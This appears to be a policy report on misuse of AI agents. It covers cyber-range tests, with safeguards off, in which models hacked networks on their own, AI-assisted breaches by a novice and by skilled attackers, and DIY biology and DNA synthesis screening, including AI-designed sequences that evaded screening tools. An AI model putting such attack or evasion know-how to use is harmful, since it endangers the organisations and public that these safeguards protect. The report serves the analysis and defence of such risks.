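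*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy cyber range in all 12 runs without human help. The median run time was 15.4 hours and the median cost was $168, while the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both Astra models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before on its ranges.

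At $168 a run, someone with $10,000 could pay for 59 attempts on a network like this one, and the test suggests they would rarely need more than one. Twelve successes in 12 runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but a much larger uncertainty is how closely the range resembles a real company under attack.

The AI Security Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use. An extortionist with an ordinary subscription would face those safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. A well-run company would have people looking for intruders, but many small organisations do not, so the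 lack of defenders is fairly realistic for them.

Even the strongest agents still fail at some of this work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top category, Elite.

### Novices and skilled attackers

Agents already supply much of the skill that novices lack for crimes committed entirely on computers. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* reports that a beginner used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to break into 14 companies and steal data. The agents surveyed the targets, wrote the code that exploited their weaknesses and collected the data. They did not make up for the attacker's inexperience at hiding, and the security researchers OALABS later recovered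 the attacker's entire working directory, which revealed the person's identity and location.

Anthropic's August 2025 report describes North Korean operatives who used Claude to win and keep remote engineering jobs at technology companies, and who appeared unable to do basic technical work without it. No comparable case is on record in laboratory biology, where the one large trial suggests that models now out of date gave at most a modest benefit.

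Skilled attackers seem to gain mainly speed and volume. Morris, in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, describes a case from Google's threat researchers in which a suspected criminal who had already broken into a cloud system used AI to build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reports that in June 2026 an agent managed much, but not all, of a ransomware attack. The methods are mostly old. Paubox cites figures from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with one known precedent or none.

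Some of the results in Verizon's report came from Anthropic, where Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts. They question the common assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication, or the number of techniques they use, indicates how dangerous the attacker is. For example, a provider that concentrated on customers who sounded like experts would have missed the beginner who breached 14 companies with vague prompts.

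States may gain least in relative terms because they already have skilled staff. Chan and colleagues point out that even a small improvement could matter more for states, since they can combine it with specialists, proprietary data and advanced laboratories. The Chinese campaign is weak evidence either way. It succeeded against few of its targets, but nobody outside the group knows how many it would have reached without an agent.

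### Why published incidents undercount misuse

A case of misuse becomes public only if someone notices the attack, establishes that the attacker used AI, and publishes the finding. Victims can often do only the first, because an intruder's commands may look much the same whether a person or an agent typed them. Anthropic discovered the use of AI in the two 2025 campaigns because the attackers were using its own service. Researchers discovered it in the Mexican case and the beginner's case because the attackers had left their files exposed.

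Both routes skew the published record. Providers have no logs from models that people run privately, so hosted models are probably overrepresented. Investigators who rely on exposed files find careless attackers more often than careful ones. In an invented example, 100 novices and 100 experts each carry out an attack with an agent, and investigators recover the files of 20 novices and 2 experts. Novices would account for 91% of the published cases but half of the attacks.

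Providers also choose which cases to publish. In September 2026 Anthropic described operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which it said were its most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse. Routine fraud is therefore likely to be underrepresented. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved the company's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. That may mean the restrictions on those models work, or that Anthropic has not caught the people misusing them.

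Incident databases inherit these gaps and have problems of their own. The OECD's entry *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026) covers a Google report on attacks around the world during 2025 and 2026, so a count of entries would treat many attacks as one. Publication can also lag, as when Gambit held back its full report on the Mexican breaches until April, about two months after they ended, to give the victims time to respond.

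Published cases set a minimum for the amount of misuse, and a rise in their number may come from more attacks or from better detection. Providers that look harder for misuse tend to find more of it, which gives companies a reason not to publish what they find.

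## Do-it-yourself biology: opening a laboratory science to amateurs

When people began doing biology at home and in shared amateur laboratories, officials and journalists worried that these amateurs would cause epidemics. No such epidemic is on record, but the reasons for that may not apply to AI agents.

### How amateurs got laboratories

In 2005 the researcher Rob Carlson wrote in *Wired* about a laboratory he had built in his garage with equipment bought online. Three years later Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell launched DIYbio, an online message board that became the movement's main network. Kuiken (2020) dates its first official American meeting to May 2008. Early members met in bars to do simple experiments such as extracting DNA from strawberries.

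The 2008 recession helped amateurs get laboratory equipment, according to *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013), because shrinking biotechnology companies sold used machines on eBay. Meanwhile, the cost of reading and writing DNA fell far enough for hobbyists to afford it. Amateurs also designed a $600 kit for building a PCR machine, which copies DNA. Professional suppliers charged more than $2,000 for one. Groups began pooling their equipment in rented space. Genspace, in Brooklyn, opened the first of these community laboratories in December 2010, and by 2013 there were at least 14 in Europe and North America. Membership cost roughly $85 to $100 a month.

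Mail-order kits later let people do some genetic engineering without a laboratory. A *New Yorker* writer with almost no experience in genetics used a $209 kit to edit a bacterial gene over a weekend (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023, *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation*). The kit used CRISPR, a tool that has made gene editing much cheaper and easier.

### Rules inside the shared laboratories

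Most community laboratories allow only Biosafety Level 1 work, which covers organisms that don't cause disease and that people can handle on an open bench. At Genspace, the directors assessed each new member and project, and consulted a committee of professors and biosafety officers when a project was beyond their expertise. Directors of most laboratories also approved the materials that members brought in or took away. The directors were in effect using early versions of KYC, capability gating and monitoring. Members also worked in the same room, where they could notice if someone did anything odd.

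The movement's written codes were much weaker than these house rules. European groups drafted a code in London in May 2011, and North American groups drafted another in San Francisco in July, according to DIYbio. Both call for openness and peaceful purposes, but on safety each contains only the words "Adopt safe practices." Nobody had to sign them, and the movement has not formally revised either since, according to DIYbio's *Code of Ethics*. Some amateurs wanted a different ethic. *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* describes Meredith Patterson's *Biopunk Manifesto*, which accepted responsibility for the effects of research but rejected the precautionary principle as paternalistic.

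For a time, amateurs could also get professional advice. In 2013 DIYbio launched a free service in which volunteer biosafety experts answered questions, but it closed because liability insurance cost too much. DIYbio largely stopped operating in 2018. Volunteers published a 260-page safety handbook in 2020, with some advice for home laboratories but no specific recommendations on CRISPR. By 2023, Mehlman and colleagues could find only one online platform where people working alone could still ask for advice.

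### Outreach and law

The FBI was aggressive at first, raiding basement laboratories in 2004 and 2008 on suspicion that they held dangerous chemicals. From 2009 the bureau sent observers to amateurs' meetings instead, and in 2011 and 2012 it held conferences with leading members of the movement. Edward You, the agent who led this work, told an audience in 2010 that the FBI was a law enforcement agency, not a regulator. At the 2012 conference the bureau offered to act as a link between amateurs and local police and fire departments, according to a transcript on diyhpl.us.

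Outreach gave laboratory members someone to call about a suspicious visitor and taught agents what ordinary amateur work looked like, so they could recognise a false alarm. It was also a form of surveillance, and the amateurs knew it. Bobe joked in 2010 that 30% of the people on DIYbio's mailing list were spammers and the rest were law-enforcement officials. O'Reilly's *DIYbio and the "New FBI"* gives a sceptical account of the 2012 conference, where agents kept assuring attendees that they worked for the "new FBI".

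The main argument for outreach over prohibition is that a ban would lead amateurs to work in secret, where nobody could watch or advise them. Germany offers a partial comparison, since its law forbids gene editing outside licensed laboratories. German amateurs interviewed for *Make your own laboratory* reported little or no contact with regulators, though some wanted more. This fits the argument but doesn't show that the law caused the lack of contact, and there seems to be no good count of secret experiments in either country.

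Binding rules aimed at amateurs are rare in the United States. California passed one in 2019, after Jo Zayner, whose company sells CRISPR kits, livestreamed a self-injection of gene-edited DNA. The law took effect in January 2020, according to the Progress Educational Trust. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22949.50* requires sellers of gene therapy kits to state on their website and on the package that the kit is not for self-administration. Sellers don't have to ask who is buying the kit or why. *MIT Technology Review* found that no product then on sale met the law's definition of a gene therapy kit, so the law probably changed less in practice than Genspace's house rules did.

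The federal Food and Drug Administration claims broader powers. In 2017 it warned that selling do-it-yourself gene therapy kits without its approval was illegal. But it has little authority over a person who experiments at home and sells nothing. Mehlman and colleagues found no enforcement action against any amateur.

### Who took part and what they did

The best figures come from a survey that Grushkin and colleagues ran for the Wilson Center, an American research institute, in early 2013. It drew 359 replies from a movement of perhaps 3,000 to 4,000 people. Of the respondents, 19% had a doctorate-level degree and another 27% had a master's. Many used more than one workplace; 46% worked in community laboratories, 35% in hackerspaces (shared workshops for technology projects) and 26% at home. Only 8% worked exclusively at home.

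Most of the work was elementary. In the previous two years, 45% of respondents had added a gene to bacteria and 13% had synthesised a gene. Twelve of the 210 people who answered a question about biosafety had worked, mostly with human cells, at Biosafety Level 2, which covers moderate hazards. Respondents were less hostile to government than their reputation suggested. Three-quarters opposed additional oversight at the time, but 43% thought it would be appropriate in future.

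The researchers recruited through the message board, laboratories and community leaders, so they were least likely to reach people working in secret. If the 8% figure held for the whole movement, about 240 to 320 people were working only at home, and the true number could be higher. The figures also predate cheap CRISPR kits. There appears to be no later survey of comparable scope, and researchers have since relied more on interviews and observation, as Wexler, Choi and colleagues (2023) did in *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science*.

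As of 2023, Mehlman and colleagues knew of no reports of dangerous lapses in community laboratories. They considered some self-experiments outside these laboratories troubling, but these did not appear to have caused serious harm. Minor accidents may well have gone unreported, though an outbreak would have been hard to hide.

### Why the feared harm did not appear

Fears about amateur biology did not come true, but that is a reason to discount fears about wide access to AI agents only if the same things that kept amateur biology safe also apply to agents.

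Good norms may help explain the absence of known serious harm to others. A malicious newcomer to Genspace would have had to get past the directors and then work beside people who might ask questions. But the norms had little influence on people who worked at home, and the self-experimenters openly defied them. Neither group is known to have caused such harm either, which suggests that norms were not the only reason.

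The small number of participants could by itself explain the record. At the invented rate used earlier, one attempt per 100,000 people each year, 4,000 amateurs would make one attempt every 25 years, even without any norms.

A clean record in such a small group is also weak evidence about a large one. Suppose 4,000 people practised amateur biology for ten years, or 40,000 person-years, without a serious attack. If the true rate were 1 attack per 13,000 person-years, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none, so a rate that high is only just implausible. The same rate among a billion users would produce about 75,000 attacks a year. This figure shows how much danger the amateurs' record fails to rule out, but it is not a forecast for agents.

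The work was also difficult. Many amateurs were still learning basic techniques, and doing serious harm would have required much more skill, as well as access to dangerous organisms. Restrictions on materials, including voluntary checks by companies that sell DNA, may also have helped prevent harm. Luck could have played a part, though not necessarily an extraordinary one, since few people were involved.

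These factors all operated at once, so the record can't show how much each contributed. The advice service closed and DIYbio wound down without any reported rise in harm, so probably neither was essential. Difficulty and small numbers seem to deserve more credit than the codes of ethics.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

How long the difficulty will last depends partly on tacit knowledge, the unwritten practical skill at issue in the novice trials. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, argue that discussions of bioterrorism overlook it. They distinguish three kinds. Weak tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that people learn only by doing. Collective tacit knowledge develops among people with different expertise who work together, and no one member has all of it.

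Amateurs ran into the somatic kind almost immediately. At MadLab in Manchester, a group comparing home-made and commercial PCR machines found that the hardest part was using a micropipette, a hand-held tool for moving tiny volumes of liquid. The more experienced members said it had taken them weeks to learn.

Professionals depend on tacit knowledge too. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet weapons plant in Kazakhstan that received samples and extensive written protocols from the institute that designed an anthrax weapon. Production still took five years, and the plant's staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only after the designers came to work alongside them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI doesn't remove this barrier, because its instructions are only more written information, and a novice can't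 tell when they are wrong.

Brent and McKelvey, two researchers at RAND, disagree. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) argues that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. Their main historical case is a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training who learned difficult chemistry from online sources and built a bomb. As *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains, they break tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and argue that AI models could put guidance on each into words. They also report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a test case in virology, though that evidence comes from conversations with the models rather than laboratory work.

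The bomber's success shows that an untrained person working alone can master a demanding technical project, but not how many others tried and gave up. Chemistry may also be a poor guide to biology, although Brent and McKelvey consider the bomber's work more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses. Olvera points out in *Tacit Knowledge* that living contaminants multiply, so a small lapse can ruin a culture and leave a beginner wondering for weeks what went wrong. A reader with laboratory experience replied that Olvera was exaggerating, and that basic coordination and first-year university training were enough for most of the techniques described.

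The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. The Soviet case concerns producing a weapon at an industrial plant, which takes many kinds of expertise, while the RAND argument is mostly about what one determined person can learn to do. AI could quite possibly help someone through a difficult experiment and still leave them far from a working weapon.

Tacit knowledge can also become easier to pass on. Hong and colleagues suggest that augmented-reality interfaces might teach novices manual skills better than text does. Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots would eventually make much of this expertise transferable. The Belfer Center lists AI's ability to "substitute for previously tacit knowledge" among the most immediate risks. The need for tacit knowledge probably still delays most amateurs considerably, but a government that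 relies on this barrier could lose its protection without changing any rule.

### What carries over to AI agents

Norms in amateur biology worked best where people met. A Genspace member had to explain a project to the directors and carry it out in front of other people. Someone using an AI agent may be alone. The provider of a hosted model can monitor use, which replaces some of the oversight that other members gave, but nobody monitors a downloaded model that a person runs at home. Norms may have more effect in workplaces, where an employee's colleagues can see what the company's agents are doing.

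Amateur biologists also have to learn skills such as using a micropipette one person at a time, whereas an agent that can break into a network can do it for 1,000 people as soon as they have access. The need for each person to learn the skill is one of the likeliest reasons for biology's good record. That need is already disappearing for crimes committed entirely on computers, though it still gives some protection where the work is physical.

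Outreach is harder to extend to a billion agent users. The FBI could meet much of the amateur biology movement by visiting a few dozen groups, and most members wanted to talk about their work. Even within biotechnology, newcomers have become too varied to reach as easily, and some have never encountered the field's ethics codes, according to *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025). Authorities could still build relationships with groups that bring many agent users together, such as security researchers and open-source developers. Those groups would then have someone to call, but this outreach would miss people who avoid such groups.

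Amateur radio offers a model for giving a community more responsibility than a voluntary code does. In the United States, licensed volunteers examine new operators under the federal regulator's supervision, and Mehlman and colleagues suggest that community laboratories could similarly license people to buy biological materials. A comparable scheme could certify independent security testers who have no employer to vouch for them. It would need steady funding, since the biosafety advice service had willing experts but failed over an insurance bill.

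Grushkin and colleagues also recommended agreeing in advance on benchmarks for when amateurs should face more oversight, based on the state of the technology, amateurs' access to it and the size of the community. This advice suits agents, because all three can change within months. The researchers wanted policymakers to limit discussions of risk to the next five to seven years, but even that is much too long for agents.

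## Gene synthesis screening: checking the order and the customer

An AI agent can find a DNA sequence for the amateur biologist in minutes, but he needs the physical DNA to use it in his garage, and he would normally order that from a company. The company can check both the sequence and the customer before shipping, and some suppliers have done so voluntarily since the 2000s. On 5 November 2026 the US government adopted a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that make both checks to a verified standard.

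### Why synthetic DNA is a chokepoint

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, and a computer can store their order as text. Synthesis turns that text into a molecule that a living cell can copy. Chan and colleagues call synthesis a critical control point because every digital design has to pass through it. A check at this step therefore works the same way whether the designer was an expert, a novice or an AI agent.

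Officials began to worry about this step in 2002, when a team in New York made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that the experiment did not surprise biologists, but it showed policymakers that a person might obtain a virus without a sample of it.

An order for DNA also shows both what somebody wants and who wants it, as *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the American think tank IFP, points out. Most other laboratory purchases show much less, since a pipette, for example, is equally useful for any project.

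A chokepoint also needs few enough suppliers for checks to work, and synthetic DNA meets this condition less well. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, count more than 700 known providers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have publicly identifiable screening. Others may screen without advertising it, but a buyer who wants to avoid checks can probably find a provider that doesn't screen.

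### One order, step by step

Suppose a university researcher developing a vaccine orders a gene found in a regulated virus. The supplier's software first compares the sequence with databases of known organisms and toxins. Under 2010 guidance from the US health department, the software flags the order if part of it is closer to a regulated organism or toxin than to anything unregulated. It also translates the DNA into the protein it would produce and compares that, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein.

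The researcher's gene comes from a regulated virus, so the software flags it. An expert then has to decide whether the gene is harmful, since related organisms share many genes and the match may be to a harmless one. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, has used a protocol since 2009 that lets the expert accept the order, accept it subject to a further check on the customer, or reject it.

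Every customer of an IGSC member gives a name, address and institution, and the supplier checks the name against government lists. If an order is flagged, the supplier also asks what the DNA is for and independently confirms that the buyer's institution exists and does that kind of work. The vaccine researcher has a university post and has published papers on the virus, so the supplier ships the gene. If she could not explain the order, the supplier would refuse it, and would report her to the FBI if the order remained suspicious.

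The supplier keeps a record in either case. The 2010 guidance recommended keeping it for eight years, because American prosecutors have that long to charge someone with possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose.

If the amateur biologist ordered a gene that makes bacteria glow, the order would raise no flag and he would need to pass only a basic identity check. He would have much more trouble buying the vaccine researcher's gene, because IGSC members have promised since 2017 to supply sequences from regulated pathogens only to genuine government, university, non-profit and industrial laboratories. That excludes people working in a garage, whatever their intentions.

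### Why each check needs the other

A vaccine researcher and someone who wants to hurt people could order the same gene, so DNA providers can't distinguish them by checking only the sequence. If providers checked only the customer, they would approve anything a respectable scientist ordered and would have to fully investigate every buyer of harmless DNA.

An invented example shows how much it helps to combine the sequence check and the customer check. Suppose one order in a million is malicious. The sequence check flags 95% of malicious orders and 1% of lawful ones. The customer check flags 90% of malicious buyers and 1% of lawful ones, and the two checks' errors are unrelated.

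| Supplier's rule | Lawful orders refused, per million | Chance of stopping the malicious order |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every flagged sequence | 10,000 | 95% |
| Refuse every buyer who fails the customer check | 10,000 | 90% |
| Refuse if either check fails | 19,900 | 99.5% |
| Refuse only if both checks fail | 100 | 85.5% |

Refusing an order only when both checks fail cuts the number of wrongly refused customers a hundredfold, but lets more malicious orders through than either check would alone. Most screening follows roughly this rule, because a supplier that refused 1% of honest customers would lose business.

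The example also shows that the cost lies in expert review. Reviewing about 10,000 flags at half an hour each takes 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three people. Epstein and colleagues report that suppliers complained about this cost in 2020. The price of making DNA had fallen steadily while the experts' salaries had not, so screening took a growing share of the cost of an order.

### From voluntary screening to a condition of funding

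Blue Heron Biotech, an American supplier, was among the first to screen orders. It tested early screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. Many of its competitors did not screen. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to buy a short fragment of smallpox DNA, which scientists had helped make as harmless as possible. Suppliers formed their first international consortium that summer, partly to reduce misuse and partly to influence any regulation before something went wrong.

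Three years later they disagreed about how much screening to do, in what *Nature* called a "standards war". Two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed to compare orders automatically with a list of dangerous sequences that they would keep up to date. Human experts would not review the results, which made the method faster and cheaper but less thorough. After criticism, the two firms withdrew the plan within months and then helped to found the IGSC, whose protocol requires expert review.

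The US guidance of 2010 was voluntary, but a 2015 review found that most suppliers followed it. The review suggested that the government could strengthen their incentive by requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that complied. Nobody acted on this suggestion nationally for almost a decade. Wheeler and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening* that no country yet legally required screening.

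The 2024 US framework adopted the idea. From 26 April 2025, it was to require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that declared themselves compliant. Nine days after that date, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months. In the meantime, according to Epstein and colleagues, some academic researchers were unsure which rules applied to them.

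### The national policy of November 2026

The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), takes effect in phases and comes into full force in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by staff at NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy in detail.

| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
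|---|---|---|
| Who must buy from approved suppliers | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same, including subrecipients |
| Length of sequence to screen | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides or more |
| Evidence that a supplier complies | The supplier's own declaration | Certification, and use of a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
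| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Benchtop synthesisers | Checks on who buys the machine | Checks on the buyer and on each job |

The shorter threshold can catch dangerous fragments that a screen for only long matches would miss. But shorter matches are more likely to be coincidences, so it will probably also produce more false alarms for experts to clear.

A screener is the software or service that checks the sequence, and many suppliers use one built by another organisation. NIST will write the standards for screeners and maintain the list of sequences of concern. It will also red-team screeners and suppliers by trying to get past them. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. The decision to report will therefore depend less on the supplier, which has the most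 to lose from offending a customer.

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA inside the customer's own laboratory. After selling one, the supplier no longer sees what the customer makes, just as a developer no longer sees how people use a model they have downloaded. NSTM-6 therefore requires the machine to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. A laboratory can run it offline only to a limited extent and under conditions that NIST has verified.

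The penalties fall on the buyer. The policy makes compliance relevant to federal payments under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. A researcher who violates the policy can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal funding for up to five years. The violation can also count against their institution, which gives universities a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy.

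### Criticisms and replies

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news report on the new rules, cites *Science* as reporting that three American specialists welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he worries that NIST has a great deal to do in little time and without assured funding. NTI notes that the policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding. This concern seems hard to answer, because a screener that NIST has not had time to test is little better than one that certifies itself.

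Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but objects that a determined buyer could still avoid notice by placing small orders with several suppliers. One reply is that the buyer would then have more laboratory work to do, and assembling fragments correctly takes skill, though this becomes less of an obstacle as methods improve. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, published for Sentinel Bio, that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own. Sentinel Bio, which funds screening work, is supporting ways to screen shorter fragments.

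Esvelt also expects universities' biosafety officers to face a heavy workload. In *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight*, Gillum and Moritz warn that such rules may overburden poorly resourced institutions and add little protection. Free screening software only partly answers this objection, because it saves suppliers money but does not help universities supervise their purchases. A small college with one biosafety officer could struggle to follow the policy even if its scientists never order anything dangerous.

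Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only in the United States and only to new benchtop machines. It encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in use. She adds that people can modify an organism without synthesising its DNA from scratch. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks.

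American rules may reduce risk abroad despite their geographical limit. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers that want their business have to meet American rules. They think rules covering the American market could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. This assumes that suppliers apply the same checks to all their customers and that the rules cover the whole American market, but NSTM-6 does not cover all of it. The older machines are a harder problem. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

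### How screening performs in tests

In 2024 Esvelt and two colleagues reported that 36 of 38 suppliers were willing to fill test orders that the researchers thought should have caused concern. Twelve of the companies belonged to the IGSC. The consortium called the study misleading because the suppliers knew the orders came from people connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and said its members had screened the sequences and the customers correctly.

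The two sides disagree partly about what the test measured. Screening worked as intended if suppliers noticed the sequence, looked into the buyer and decided that an MIT laboratory was entitled to it, but it failed if they never noticed the sequence, since the buyer's reputation was then irrelevant. The result of 36 out of 38 doesn't show which happened. A better test would order the same sequence through several kinds of buyer, which would also show how much a well-known institution's name helps an order get filled.

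A survey in the same year supports the narrower claim that screening quality varied. Researchers interviewed 18 companies involved in screening and found that they differed in how sensitive their methods were and how they monitored their own performance. The researchers attributed these differences to the lack of standardised oversight.

In the best-known test of screening software, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that thousands of AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins got past screening tools (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*). The team, which included people from Microsoft, DNA suppliers and screening organisations, then helped develop a fix. In a second attempt, the repaired software flagged all but 3% of the malicious orders, according to Epstein and colleagues. The result shows that testers and suppliers can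 quickly fix a known weakness when they work together, but it provides little evidence about weaknesses that nobody has yet looked for.

More ways to evade screening will probably appear. Chan and colleagues report that AI agents have outscored the median expert on a test that included evading screening. The official lists are also short, with 63 regulated agents and toxins, or about 150 items including those under export control, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. CSIS expects checks against such lists to miss future AI-generated sequences that don't resemble anything on them.

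The alternative is to judge a sequence by what it does, but biologists often don't know. The final 2024 framework covered only those genes from regulated organisms that contribute to disease or toxicity, whereas its draft had covered any sequence unique to those organisms. The narrower definition avoids flagging harmless genes, but it misses harmful ones whose function is unknown. Mehta and Hopkins are hopeful about NIST's work on tests of what screeners can detect. Such tests should hold up better than a fixed list.

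### The pending bills and other countries' rules

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would extend screening to every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis equipment to people in the United States, regardless of the buyer or the source of funding. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 29 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee.

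The bill gives the Commerce Department a year to write regulations and requires it to update them at least every two years. Suppliers would face audits and adversarial tests at random intervals. They would also have to send information about potentially dangerous orders to a shared system that can detect an order split among several companies, without exposing customers' confidential work. A court could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company. To limit the burden, the bill would let suppliers offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and would exempt clearly harmless products from customer screening.

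The bill is less specific than NSTM-6 about benchtop machines. It covers their manufacturers but does not state that a machine must refuse unauthorised jobs, so any such requirement would depend on the regulations.

The House of Representatives has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. On 12 November NTI urged the sponsors to combine the two bills, with the aim of passing a single law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. NTI wants the combined law to cover sales to foreign customers explicitly and to have NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

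Support for a law is unusually broad. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published on 3 June, calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to a page by FAI, one of the organisers (*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The AI executives were asking Congress to regulate another industry, which would put little burden on their own companies. The manufacturers' signatures are better evidence that the burden is tolerable, although a firm that already screens also gains from a law that binds its cheaper rivals.

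Mehta and Hopkins compare the position abroad, where the European Union has proposed the strictest rules.

| Place | Who has to screen | Enforcement | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (NSTM-6) | Suppliers that want federally funded customers | Loss of the buyer's funding | Full force in October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Nobody, since the guidance is voluntary | None comparable to the American funding condition | Published in October 2024 |
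| European Union | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | National audits, and fines of up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Private as well as public bodies, under a framework that regulators would write | Left to the regulators | Stalled by March 2026 over other parts of the bill, on genetic modification |

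The European fines could be far larger than the American damages. A 5% fine would be €10 million for a supplier with annual revenue of €200 million. British suppliers face no such penalty, but under the British guidance they should have customers update their details every 18 months, which would help catch a buyer whose job or purpose has changed.

### Four lessons for AI agents

Voluntary rules let companies that skip checks undercut those that make them. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* explains that the supplier pays for screening while society as a whole gets the benefit, so even companies that believe in screening have less and less reason to invest in it. The preamble to NSTM-6 notes that responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip safeguards. In 2009, however, the cheaper standard lost without any law. But the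 firms involved were large and cared about their reputations, and a small supplier with few public customers has less to fear from criticism. AI companies may face the same pressure if only some ask for proof of identity.

A law requiring screening could itself harm competition, because large companies can more easily afford to comply. But Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, argue that uniform standards would help smaller suppliers by making clear what they have to do, and that free software has reduced the cost. They cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. That ratio is uncertain because it depends on how likely a serious attack is, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

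Independent testing finds weaknesses that self-certification misses. Under the 2024 framework, a supplier could have declared its screening adequate in good faith while using software that missed thousands of AI-designed variants. Suppliers and screening organisations helped find that weakness, so testers don't need to be hostile to the industry, but they do need to try seriously to defeat the screening. An AI company's claim that its safeguards work should be tested in the same way.

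Suppliers that cannot see each other's orders miss patterns. Suppose each supplier has a 3% chance of missing a dangerous order, and a buyer refused by one tries the next. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 suppliers accepts the order is about 46%. If the first refusal alerted all the other suppliers, the chance would be 3%. Real misses are not independent, since many suppliers use similar software, but the case for sharing warnings doesn't depend on the exact figure.

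In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a clearinghouse that would look for related orders at different companies, and the Senate bill would create something similar 22 years later. Obstacles include competition among companies and customers' trade secrets, though newer tools can compare encrypted orders without revealing them. The problem is likely to be at least as serious for AI agents, because somebody could divide a project among agents from several providers, each of which would see only an ordinary task.

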